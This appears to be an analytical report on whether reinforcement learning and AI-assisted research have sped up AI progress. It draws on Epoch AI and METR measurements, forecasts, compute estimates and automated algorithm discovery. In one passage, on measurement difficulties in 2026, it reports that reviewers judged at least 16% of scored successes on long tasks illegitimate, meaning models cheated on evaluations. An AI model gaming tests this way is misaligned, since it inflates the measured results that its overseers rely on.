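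Epoch AI and Ord agree that RL helps largely by making long answers useful. A model without this training gets little from 30 times as many tokens, because it has not learned to work through a problem at that length. How much of the gain is credited to RL and how much to inference depends partly on how it is counted. Ord's chart for Claude 3.7 Sonnet uses Epoch AI's data, yet Epoch AI split that model's gain about evenly between training and longer reasoning. Some tasks were beyond the older models with any amount of inference compute, so the effect of RL on those tasks has no equivalent in extra tokens.

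Long answers may not stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. The savings on real work may be smaller, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks. Anyone who wants the best result available today still has to pay today's price.

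Compute alone doesn't explain how the recent gains began. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's large lead over GPT-4o to a major algorithmic innovation rather than to much more training compute. Researchers can develop more new methods, so gains could continue even if RL compute has room for only one easy increase.

### Two forecasts of slower progress

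The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought that much more RL might produce models with time horizons of eight hours by August 2025. That month, he wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress had instead been somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. Time horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt noted that the data would also fit a one-time gain when o3 came out, followed by a return to roughly the old pace. He forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years.

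METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the measurements. The doubling time over the whole record was still 196.5 days, but horizons since 2024 seemed to be doubling about every 3.5 months. A forecast from early 2026 treated this speedup as a one-time gain and predicted that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of compute. Two years at the faster rate would give 6.9 doublings instead of 3.4, so horizons would end up about 11 times as long as on the old trend. That lead, equal to two years of progress at the old rate, would remain but stop growing.

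Josh You's growth rates and Ord's slope imply a sharp slowdown once RL compute can grow only as fast as total compute. At three tenfold increases a year and 15 points per increase, RL compute adds 45 points a year to a test score. At 0.6 tenfold increases a year, the growth rate of total compute, it adds 9 points. This four-fifths drop would slow progress unless better methods, better tasks or better pretrained models made up the difference.

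### What companies spent on RL

The convergence that Josh You predicted has happened at some companies but not at others. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described RL spending as generally small, especially compared with pretraining. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team was using about 5% as much compute for post-training (the stages after pretraining, which include RL) as for pretraining. It estimated that Google had probably used less than 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that Google's share for Gemini 3 was higher but still small compared with other laboratories'.

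Some smaller companies have gone much further. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes coding software, increased RL 20-fold for its Composer 1.5 model without changing the pretrained base. Cursor used more compute on this stage than had gone into pretraining the base.

| Model or developer | RL or post-training compute relative to pretraining |
|---|---|
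| DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero, January 2025 | 4% to 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Probably under 5% |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | About equal |
| Qwen, January 2026 | About 5% |
| Composer 1.5, reported in May 2026 | More than pretraining |
| Reflection's Beam, 2026 | At least 1.7 times the GPU-hours |

These figures mix different units. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* estimated that pretraining performs about four times as many operations as RL when a company gives them equal GPU time. RL can therefore match pretraining in cost while using far fewer operations. The table also omits OpenAI and Anthropic, which matter most for the pace of the leading models. Lambert's estimate that RL now generally uses more compute than pretraining suggests that much of the industry can no longer increase RL compute cheaply.

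A developer that uses 5% as much compute for RL as for pretraining can still increase RL 20-fold, or by 1.3 tenfold steps, before the two are equal. This would less than double its total training compute and, on Ord's slope, add about 20 points. Even after reaching parity, a company might increase the compute for its final training runs faster than its overall compute budget for a while. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* found that final runs used a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Moving compute from experiments to the final run would allow another increase, but would leave less for the research that improves the methods.

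Spending on RL environments has grown too. More than 35 companies now sell them, according to Kourabi and Patel. A copy of a website on which an agent can practise often costs about $20,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds, so it has probably spent at least several million dollars on them. Surge, which supplies human experts who write and grade tasks, probably has annual revenue close to $1 billion, although not all of that is for RL.

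Coding tasks are easier to produce automatically. One public project started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and kept those that came with working tests, which left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5%. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

Developers train later models on the environments they already own, whereas the compute for a training run can be used only once. The stock of tasks can therefore keep growing even if RL compute grows more slowly. This is one way RL could continue to improve after the cheap increases in compute end.

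### Whether progress slowed in 2026

By November 2026 the predicted slowdown had not appeared. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, much shorter than both Greenblatt's 170 days and the old seven months. Early in the year, METR's Ajeya Cotra had written in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering seemed much too conservative. The early 2026 forecast allowed until 2027 for the slowdown, so it could still come true.

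Benchmarks may give too favourable a picture. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. But a shorter horizon on messy work doesn't show that progress slowed, and four months of data are too few to establish a trend.

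The pattern of model strengths in METR's tests still looks like a result of RL. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did best on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, and worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

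Fast progress in 2026 doesn't refute the view that RL's recent gains came from a one-time increase in compute, because pretraining also changed. OpenAI's data on pretraining loss show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. This is good evidence that RL, together with the longer answers it made useful, produced most of OpenAI's progress for about 18 months.

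Pretraining then began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and Cotra and Denain date the break in the trend to February 2026. Ord's argument assumed that pretraining had stalled. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, thinks the new data confirm that it had not, though Ord's description fits OpenAI's models before GPT-5.3 reasonably well. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test data are limited.

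Faster pretraining could therefore hide a slowdown in RL. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining loss broke from its trend, but two broad measures of capability did not. If pretraining was suddenly contributing more and the overall pace stayed the same, RL may have been contributing less. Another hypothesis, from METR researchers, is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Nobody has published the RL curves needed to decide between these explanations.

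The faster pretraining could itself be a one-time gain, as gw suggested. In support, gw cited OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described the pretrained model behind the March 2026 improvement as two years of research arriving at once. On this view, OpenAI used up the easy increases in RL compute and then caught up on delayed pretraining. Two one-time gains in a row would look like sustained fast progress on any chart that doesn't separate them.

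nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began that year, suggested in November 2026 that one-time gains had also arrived at different companies at different times. OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's change might simply be large-scale RL arriving later.

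METR has a different explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused much of the acceleration, but the article cites no decisive evidence.

nostalgebraist's account has a gap, because both companies kept improving at the faster rate afterwards, which a one-time gain can explain only if the increase in compute is still under way. But the account does make a prediction that others can check. Google and Alibaba were still using little RL at the start of 2026, so each should speed up once as it adds more, and should not speed up a second time for the same reason.

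## Tests for a speed-up in broad measures of AI capability

Developers publish few of their RL curves, so outside researchers look for a speed-up in measures of what finished models can do. Two such measures, Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, cover several years of models. Both have risen faster since 2024. It is less clear how much of the speed-up came from RL, and whether the pace has increased again since.

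### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because early models get almost nothing right on hard benchmarks and recent models get almost everything right on easy ones. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, which lets it compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

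This approach is called item response theory. Epoch AI also used it to build a mathematics index for its April 2026 study, with this formula:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer adjusts all these numbers until the predicted results match the real ones as closely as possible.

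Suppose a question has a difficulty of 140 and an a of 0.1. A model with an ability of 130 answers it correctly 27% of the time, which rises to 50% at 140, 73% at 150 and 88% at 160. The gain in percentage points eventually shrinks, but every ten points of ability multiply the odds of a correct answer by 2.7. A straight line on this kind of scale therefore already means that the odds grow exponentially.

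The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Scores for older models are uncertain because they took fewer of the tests. The original GPT-4, for example, had an estimated score of 126, with a range from 115 to 133.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. (It uses the geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt.) A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. One way to write the curve is:

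chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^s)

Suppose a model's odds of completing a task are (h/t)^s, where t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The exponent s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR's estimates that the best public models of early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and 1.5 hours is an eighth of 12, so 8^s = 4 and s = 2/3. On this curve, the models would complete 61% of six-hour tasks and 39% of 24-hour tasks.

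The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and models usually finish much faster. It also hides a lot of variation. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and gets mixed results on the rest.

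### Fitting one line or two

Epoch AI's first test for a speed-up used the best ECI score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. Of the 149 models in the data, 17 set a record. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to those records, then two lines that meet at a break. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the break and kept 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest errors. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

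Two lines can always fit the data at least as well as one, because they allow the slope to change. Statisticians correct for this by adding a penalty to the measure of error for each adjustable number in the fit. Epoch AI used two versions of this correction, and in both a lower total is better.

| | Penalty per free number | One line | Two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akaike criterion (AIC) | 2 | 48.8 | 43.6 |
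| Bayesian criterion (BIC) | 2.8 | 50.4 | 47.0 |

The model with a break does better under both, but not overwhelmingly. These totals imply that one line accounts for about 94% of the variation in the record scores, and two lines account for 97%. The penalty also counts the break date as a single ordinary parameter, although Epoch AI searched thousands of dates to find it, so the comparison is biased slightly in favor of the break.

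When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines scored better than one on the AIC in 90% of the samples and on the BIC in about 80%. Its 90% interval for the size of the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and its interval for when the speed-up began is March 2023 to August 2024.

That whole interval falls before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The method could explain this, because it fits two lines that have to meet and so cannot represent a sudden jump. If scores jumped in late 2024, the best fit would start the steeper line before the jump to reach the higher scores. In the time-horizon data, Epoch AI found a break in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards.

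### Predicting later models

A curve can fit past data well and still predict poorly. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to only the earlier data and measured how far its predictions were from the later data. It then added one more observation to the fit and repeated the process.

Suppose the highest score on an index is 120, 123 and 126 in three successive half-years. A straight line and a quadratic curve, which can bend, both predict 129 for the next one. The actual score is 133, so both are 4 points too low. Refitted to all four scores, the line predicts 136 and the quadratic 141. If the next score is 140, the line is off by 4 points and the quadratic by 1. The quadratic's smaller error is evidence that progress is accelerating.

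Epoch AI compared eight curves this way, mainly on their forecast errors up to six months ahead. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. Another option used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with no requirement that the lines meet.

| Measure | Main content | First forecast used data up to | Evidence of acceleration |
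|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | June 2024 | Strong |
| Time horizon (logarithm) | Software tasks | January 2024 | Strong |
| Combined mathematics index | Competition and research-level problems | September 2024 | Strong |
| WeirdML V2 index | Coding with five attempts and no outside tools | January 2025 | None |

On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The result held when Epoch AI prepared the data in different ways, such as using only the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

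In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI found that the record ECI had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6. That jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. The faster growth since then has had a larger effect, widening the gap by another eight points every year.

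Several other accelerating curves predicted about as well as the separate lines, so Epoch AI could not say whether the rate rose once or was still rising. A single rise fits the view that RL gave the field a new source of progress, while a continuing rise would mean that progress keeps getting faster. Epoch AI also decided to separate reasoning models from others after they had clearly done well, which gives the separate lines some benefit of hindsight.

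### Why the tests cannot isolate RL

Heavier RL, long written reasoning and more inference compute arrived together, so a steeper trend for reasoning models shows only that the combination helped. To isolate the share due to RL, researchers would need many models that had one of these changes without the others, and almost none exist. Epoch AI attributed roughly half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains to training and half to longer answers, but this covers only one model.

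A commenter on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggested comparing the doubling times of inference costs and time horizons. If companies were achieving longer horizons only by spending more on inference, costs should grow at least as fast as horizons. Slower cost growth would suggest that the models had improved, though the improvement could still come from pretraining, RL or better tools.

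### Whether the doubling time has shrunk again

METR's original series showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. An exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did, so there was no sign at that point that the doubling was speeding up. The evidence for a faster rate came mostly from later models and a change in the tasks.

In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It also fixed or removed tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring. The table compares results from the new task set with those from the old one, and with the figure that Kinniment and colleagues published in November.

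| Models included | Task set | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days |
| Since 2023 | January 2026 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days |
| Since 2024 | January 2026 | 89 days |
| Update of November 2026 | Longer and more open-ended tasks added | About 3.6 months (110 days) |

The doubling time clearly shortens when the series starts later. It also shortens on the original tasks, from 196 days to 109, so the new tasks did not create the speed-up, though they made it look larger. METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. For the same set of models, from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 two years later, the doubling time is 147 days with the old estimates and 116 with the new ones.

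METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated how long people would take on the other 26. If those estimates are too high, the measured time horizons of the newest models will be too long.

There is no good evidence that the doubling time has shrunk again since 2024. The November figure of 110 days is longer than January's 89 days and almost the same as the 109 days on the original tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, the source of the early 2026 forecast that progress would return to its old pace, described the January update as growth of about tenfold a year, which is also a doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The figures are consistent with one speed-up around 2024 and a roughly steady rate afterwards.

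They don't show a slowdown either, because the task set changed again. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the January tasks, and a year later the best public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. Comparing those two numbers would give only 2.3 doublings, or one every five months. But horizons measured on harder tasks come out shorter, so the numbers can't be compared directly.

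The choice of end date can matter even more. On the original tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 30 minutes in October 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a horizon of 162 minutes, on 19 November 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 289 minutes, five days later. The doubling time is 160 days if the series ends with OpenAI's model and 121 days if it ends with Anthropic's. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 on those tasks ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

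Measurement became harder still in 2026. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake in its results, and in May it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the January tasks. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Early models had almost no successes on such tasks, so any cheating that reviewers miss mostly inflates recent results and makes the trend look steeper than it is.

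ECI gives a separate check, since Epoch AI's September data run to August 2026. The record score rose at 14.0 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026. Whether there was a second speed-up after that depends on the end date. The rate is 18.4 points a year if the period ends with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but 12.1 if it ends in mid-August, because no model had beaten Fable 5 by then. The gain since February was only 6.3 points, about the width of the uncertainty range for Fable 5's score.

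The record was therefore close to its existing trend in mid-2026, with neither a second break nor the slowdown that Ord's argument about RL compute implied. A single company can still speed up without changing the industry's record much. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

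### Separating RL from pretraining

These measures can't separate the effects of RL from those of longer answers, but pretraining loss helps separate both from the effects of pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Epoch AI's September figures are slightly closer, at 129 and 147. Non-reasoning models would have needed about three years to gain the 18 points between Epoch AI's scores, but o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o. Better pretraining can explain little of this gap, so nearly all of it must come from RL, longer answers and other changes after pretraining.

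Two models are a small sample, but Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* used a larger set of reasoning models with public weights. (Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss.) Ivanov estimated that, among models with the same pretraining loss, ECI rose over time at 52% of the rate for the best open models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The result hardly changed when the loss was measured on code, web pages or other text.

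This suggests that about half of recent progress among open models came from something other than better pretraining. Possible sources include RL, longer answers, and training on the written reasoning of stronger models. If the leading closed models had the same split, about 7 of their 14 points a year would come from these sources, but Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to those models.

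In OpenAI's own data, by contrast, loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did before. The estimate comes from 13 models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code that they had not trained on. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted slopes of 0.022 a year for the earlier period and 0.156 a year for the later one. If these are in natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling by about 2% a year to falling by about 14%.

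The three METR researchers call the change very striking. Standard scaling laws would have predicted the opposite, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. If compute grows steadily, loss should fall more and more slowly. Something else must have changed, such as training methods, data or the growth rate of pretraining compute.

gw's explanation is that OpenAI was catching up on two years of delayed pretraining. According to gw, the company had far more compute than its last successful pretraining run had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. The catch-up explanation fits the timing, since about five or six months separate the model released around March 2026 from GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months.

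The size of the change is plausible too. If the new slope held for nine months, the loss fell by about 0.12, more than it had fallen from 2022 until the slope changed. The total decline since GPT-3.5 averages about 0.045 a year. If gw is right, this average is a better guide to OpenAI's underlying progress than either slope, because delays made the earlier slope too shallow and catching up made the new one too steep. A loss that kept falling at 0.156 a year well into 2027 would be strong evidence against this explanation.

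Part of the sevenfold ratio may also come from a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI's newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens tend to be longer and each is harder to predict. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If they don't, GPT-4o and later models look worse than they should compared with GPT-4, and the early line is too flat. Correcting the figures would shrink the ratio, but would not affect the steep fall in 2026 if all the recent models use the same tokenizer.

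METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. This might explain why ECI and MCI, the index in METR's November update, stayed on trend when the loss broke from its own. According to Techkoll, METR researchers presented the suggestion as a hypothesis on 5 December, in a note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

Suppose an older model scores 150 with short answers and gains 3 points each time its answers double in length. A newer model with better pretraining scores 156 with short answers but gains only 2 points per doubling. After five doublings, the older model reaches 165 and the newer one 166, so a test with long answers shows only one point of the six-point lead that came from pretraining. Nobody has published the data needed to check whether OpenAI's models behave this way. A simpler possibility is that the early ECI scores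 for 2026 are too noisy to show a change that began only in February.

On 4 December Kaplan published the loss curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls over time. We can test gw's explanation by comparing this curve with OpenAI's, because a delay inside OpenAI should not produce a break at Anthropic on the same date. The companies use different tokenizers and data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

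ECI began rising faster in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. The loss began falling faster in 2026, while ECI rose at about its usual rate. This timing makes pretraining an unlikely cause of the 2024 speed-up, at least at OpenAI, and strengthens the case that RL and longer answers together caused it.

### Whether the choice of units creates the speed-up

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can settle whether AI is accelerating. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that a rise from 120 to 130 on ECI is as large an improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. If points near the bottom represent larger improvements than points near the top, the acceleration could disappear.

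Three models that appear in both series show how much the units matter.

| Period | ECI points a year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, March 2023 to June 2024 | 3.3 | 258 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, June 2024 to August 2025 | 17.7 | 144 days |
| Speed-up | About 5 times | 1.8 times |

Progress speeds up on both measures, but by about three times as much on one as on the other. GPT-4's uncertain score may explain part of the difference. A statement like "progress is twice as fast" is still meaningless unless it names the index. The break in ECI would also disappear if each point below its April 2024 level were counted as 1.85 points.

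Lewis's objection is weaker against comparisons that need only a ranking. Reasoning models have held the ECI record since September 2024. GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning model, was released in February 2025 and scored only about as well as o1-mini had five months earlier. Stretching the scale cannot change that order. The objection is also weaker against time horizons, because hours of human work are a real unit, though doubling from one hour to two may not be the same improvement as doubling from 10 to 20.

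### Whether the speed-up extends beyond checkable tasks

ECI and time horizons both show progress speeding up in 2024, but they are not independent. Both rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers use the same kind of task in RL training, so a model could improve on both measures without improving as much elsewhere. Both also allow long answers, which favours reasoning models.

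WeirdML V2, the only measure in Epoch AI's study that showed no speed-up, limits models to five attempts and allows no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on working under such limits. If that is right, the speed-up is partly specific to the conditions that developers train for. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real speed-up.

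METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though with very different horizons. Progress is therefore unlikely to be confined to software, but this doesn't show that the rate rose in those fields too. AI agents also do worse when people judge their work. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study of code changes that recent agents wrote for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The projects' maintainers would not have accepted about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

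In the November update, models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America. Such results show that models are weaker at tasks that require judgment, but their improvement on these tasks could still be speeding up. To test this, researchers would need to compare models from before and after 2024 on the same human-judged tasks, and few benchmarks outside programming and mathematics go back that far.

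## Whether AI is now speeding up reinforcement learning research

Increasing RL compute can improve results only until the compute runs out. Acceleration could last longer if better models helped researchers find better training methods, which then produced better models. If each round of this feedback loop came sooner than the last, the doubling time would keep shrinking instead of settling at a new value.

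### Why faster research gives a smaller gain in progress

Suppose a team needs ten days to test an idea for RL training, six to write code and study results and four to wait for the training run. If AI makes the team's own work ten times as fast, the six days become 0.6 and the test takes 4.6 days, making the team 2.2 times as fast. Even if its own work took no time, the team would be only 2.5 times as fast unless it also got more compute. John Schulman made a similar point about judgment in the conversation that Patel hosted. A model can write far more code than a person without making the person 100 times as productive, because progress is then limited by whatever the model does badly.

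Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the result. If AI has doubled a company's overall rate of progress, how much faster must its researchers be working? In her model, progress comes from growth in training compute and from better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit a year. Doubling the total from two units to four, with compute still contributing one, means that methods must contribute three. Methods in turn depend on labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

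rate of improvement in methods = √(research labour × experiment compute)

The table applies this with experiment compute held fixed and half of the original progress coming from methods.

| Speed-up in research labour | Speed-up in methods | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 16 times | 4 times | 2.5 times |

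Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimates that the labour speed-up needed at the start is four to nine times. She raises this to roughly ten because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Each new improvement takes more work than the last, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new rate. The feedback loop therefore produces lasting acceleration only if each generation of models speeds up research more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

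### A learning rule found by a machine

A machine has already improved on a central part of RL, the formula that sets the targets an agent should move towards. DQN's designers wrote this formula by hand. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) replaced such formulas with a neural network that takes in a record of the agent's actions, predictions and rewards and outputs the targets.

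The search for a good rule runs in two loops. In the inner loop, many agents play games and update themselves with the network's targets. In the outer loop, the system checks how well those agents now perform, calculates what small change to the network would have made them learn better, and makes that change. *GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same procedure on a smaller scale, reports that the search replaces each agent with a new one after 20 million to 200 million steps. The rule therefore has to work for beginners as well as for well-trained agents.

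The search on the 57 Atari games produced a rule called Disco57. According to the notes in *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), agents using it reached an interquartile mean of 13.86, or 1,386% of the human level, which beat the earlier hand-designed rules. The rule also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three benchmarks that played no part in the search, which suggests it had not just specialised in the Atari games. A second rule, Disco103, came from a more varied set of environments and was stronger.

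The search took about 600 million steps per game to find the best version of Disco57, or 34.2 billion in all. Dorner's measure of sample efficiency would exclude these steps because it counts only the samples used to train the final agent. The large number of steps matters less if many people reuse the rule, and the researchers have released Disco103 for anyone to use.

This is automated research, but not yet a fast feedback loop. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) had already described a complete learning rule that a machine found using only toy environments, and agents trained with it played Atari games with some success. Finding a rule that beat the best human designs took five more years, and people still designed the search and chose the environments.

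The 2026 follow-ups make smaller advances. *GREMLIN* trains its rule on automatically generated games with 224.8 million steps, less than 1% of the number used for Disco57. Its agents receive short lists of numbers instead of images, so it explores a way to search with less compute and does not improve on the Atari record. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tests Disco103 with a teammate that is learning at the same time, a situation the original search did not include.

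Other groups use language models to write the rules. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), each candidate rule is a short program. The agent's network and training loop stay the same, so any difference in score comes from the rule. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) also uses language models to evolve RL algorithms. DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve found a new algorithm that beat the leading alternatives in games with hidden information, according to the summary *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*.

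Some of this work looks more like tuning than invention. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates practice problems in algorithm discovery, including one in which a model must improve an RL algorithm on Breakout and Freeway. Its automated system recommended a medium-sized network and adjusted learning settings. The best run it described scored 82.6 in Breakout against a baseline of 70.2, a gain smaller than the baseline's standard deviation of 22.3. AI that mainly finds better settings could still speed up progress in RL for a while, as the retuning of Rainbow did, but those gains run out.

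### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) makes the strongest case that AI is speeding up research at a leading company. From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

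METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table lists the estimates reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
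| AECI, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| A leading indicator in Anthropic's private risk report | 1.97 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the other assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about as well as the main one, so the 1.1-to-2.9 range is a better guide to what we can conclude from AECI.

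Unreleased models considerably strengthened the case. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in the rate. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a jump alone hard to believe, though a jump combined with a smaller change in slope still fits. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with both changes and found a slope about 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump came from a larger class of model whose compute was above trend, in which case part of the lead could fade.

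Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR subjectively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. On that estimate, if Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

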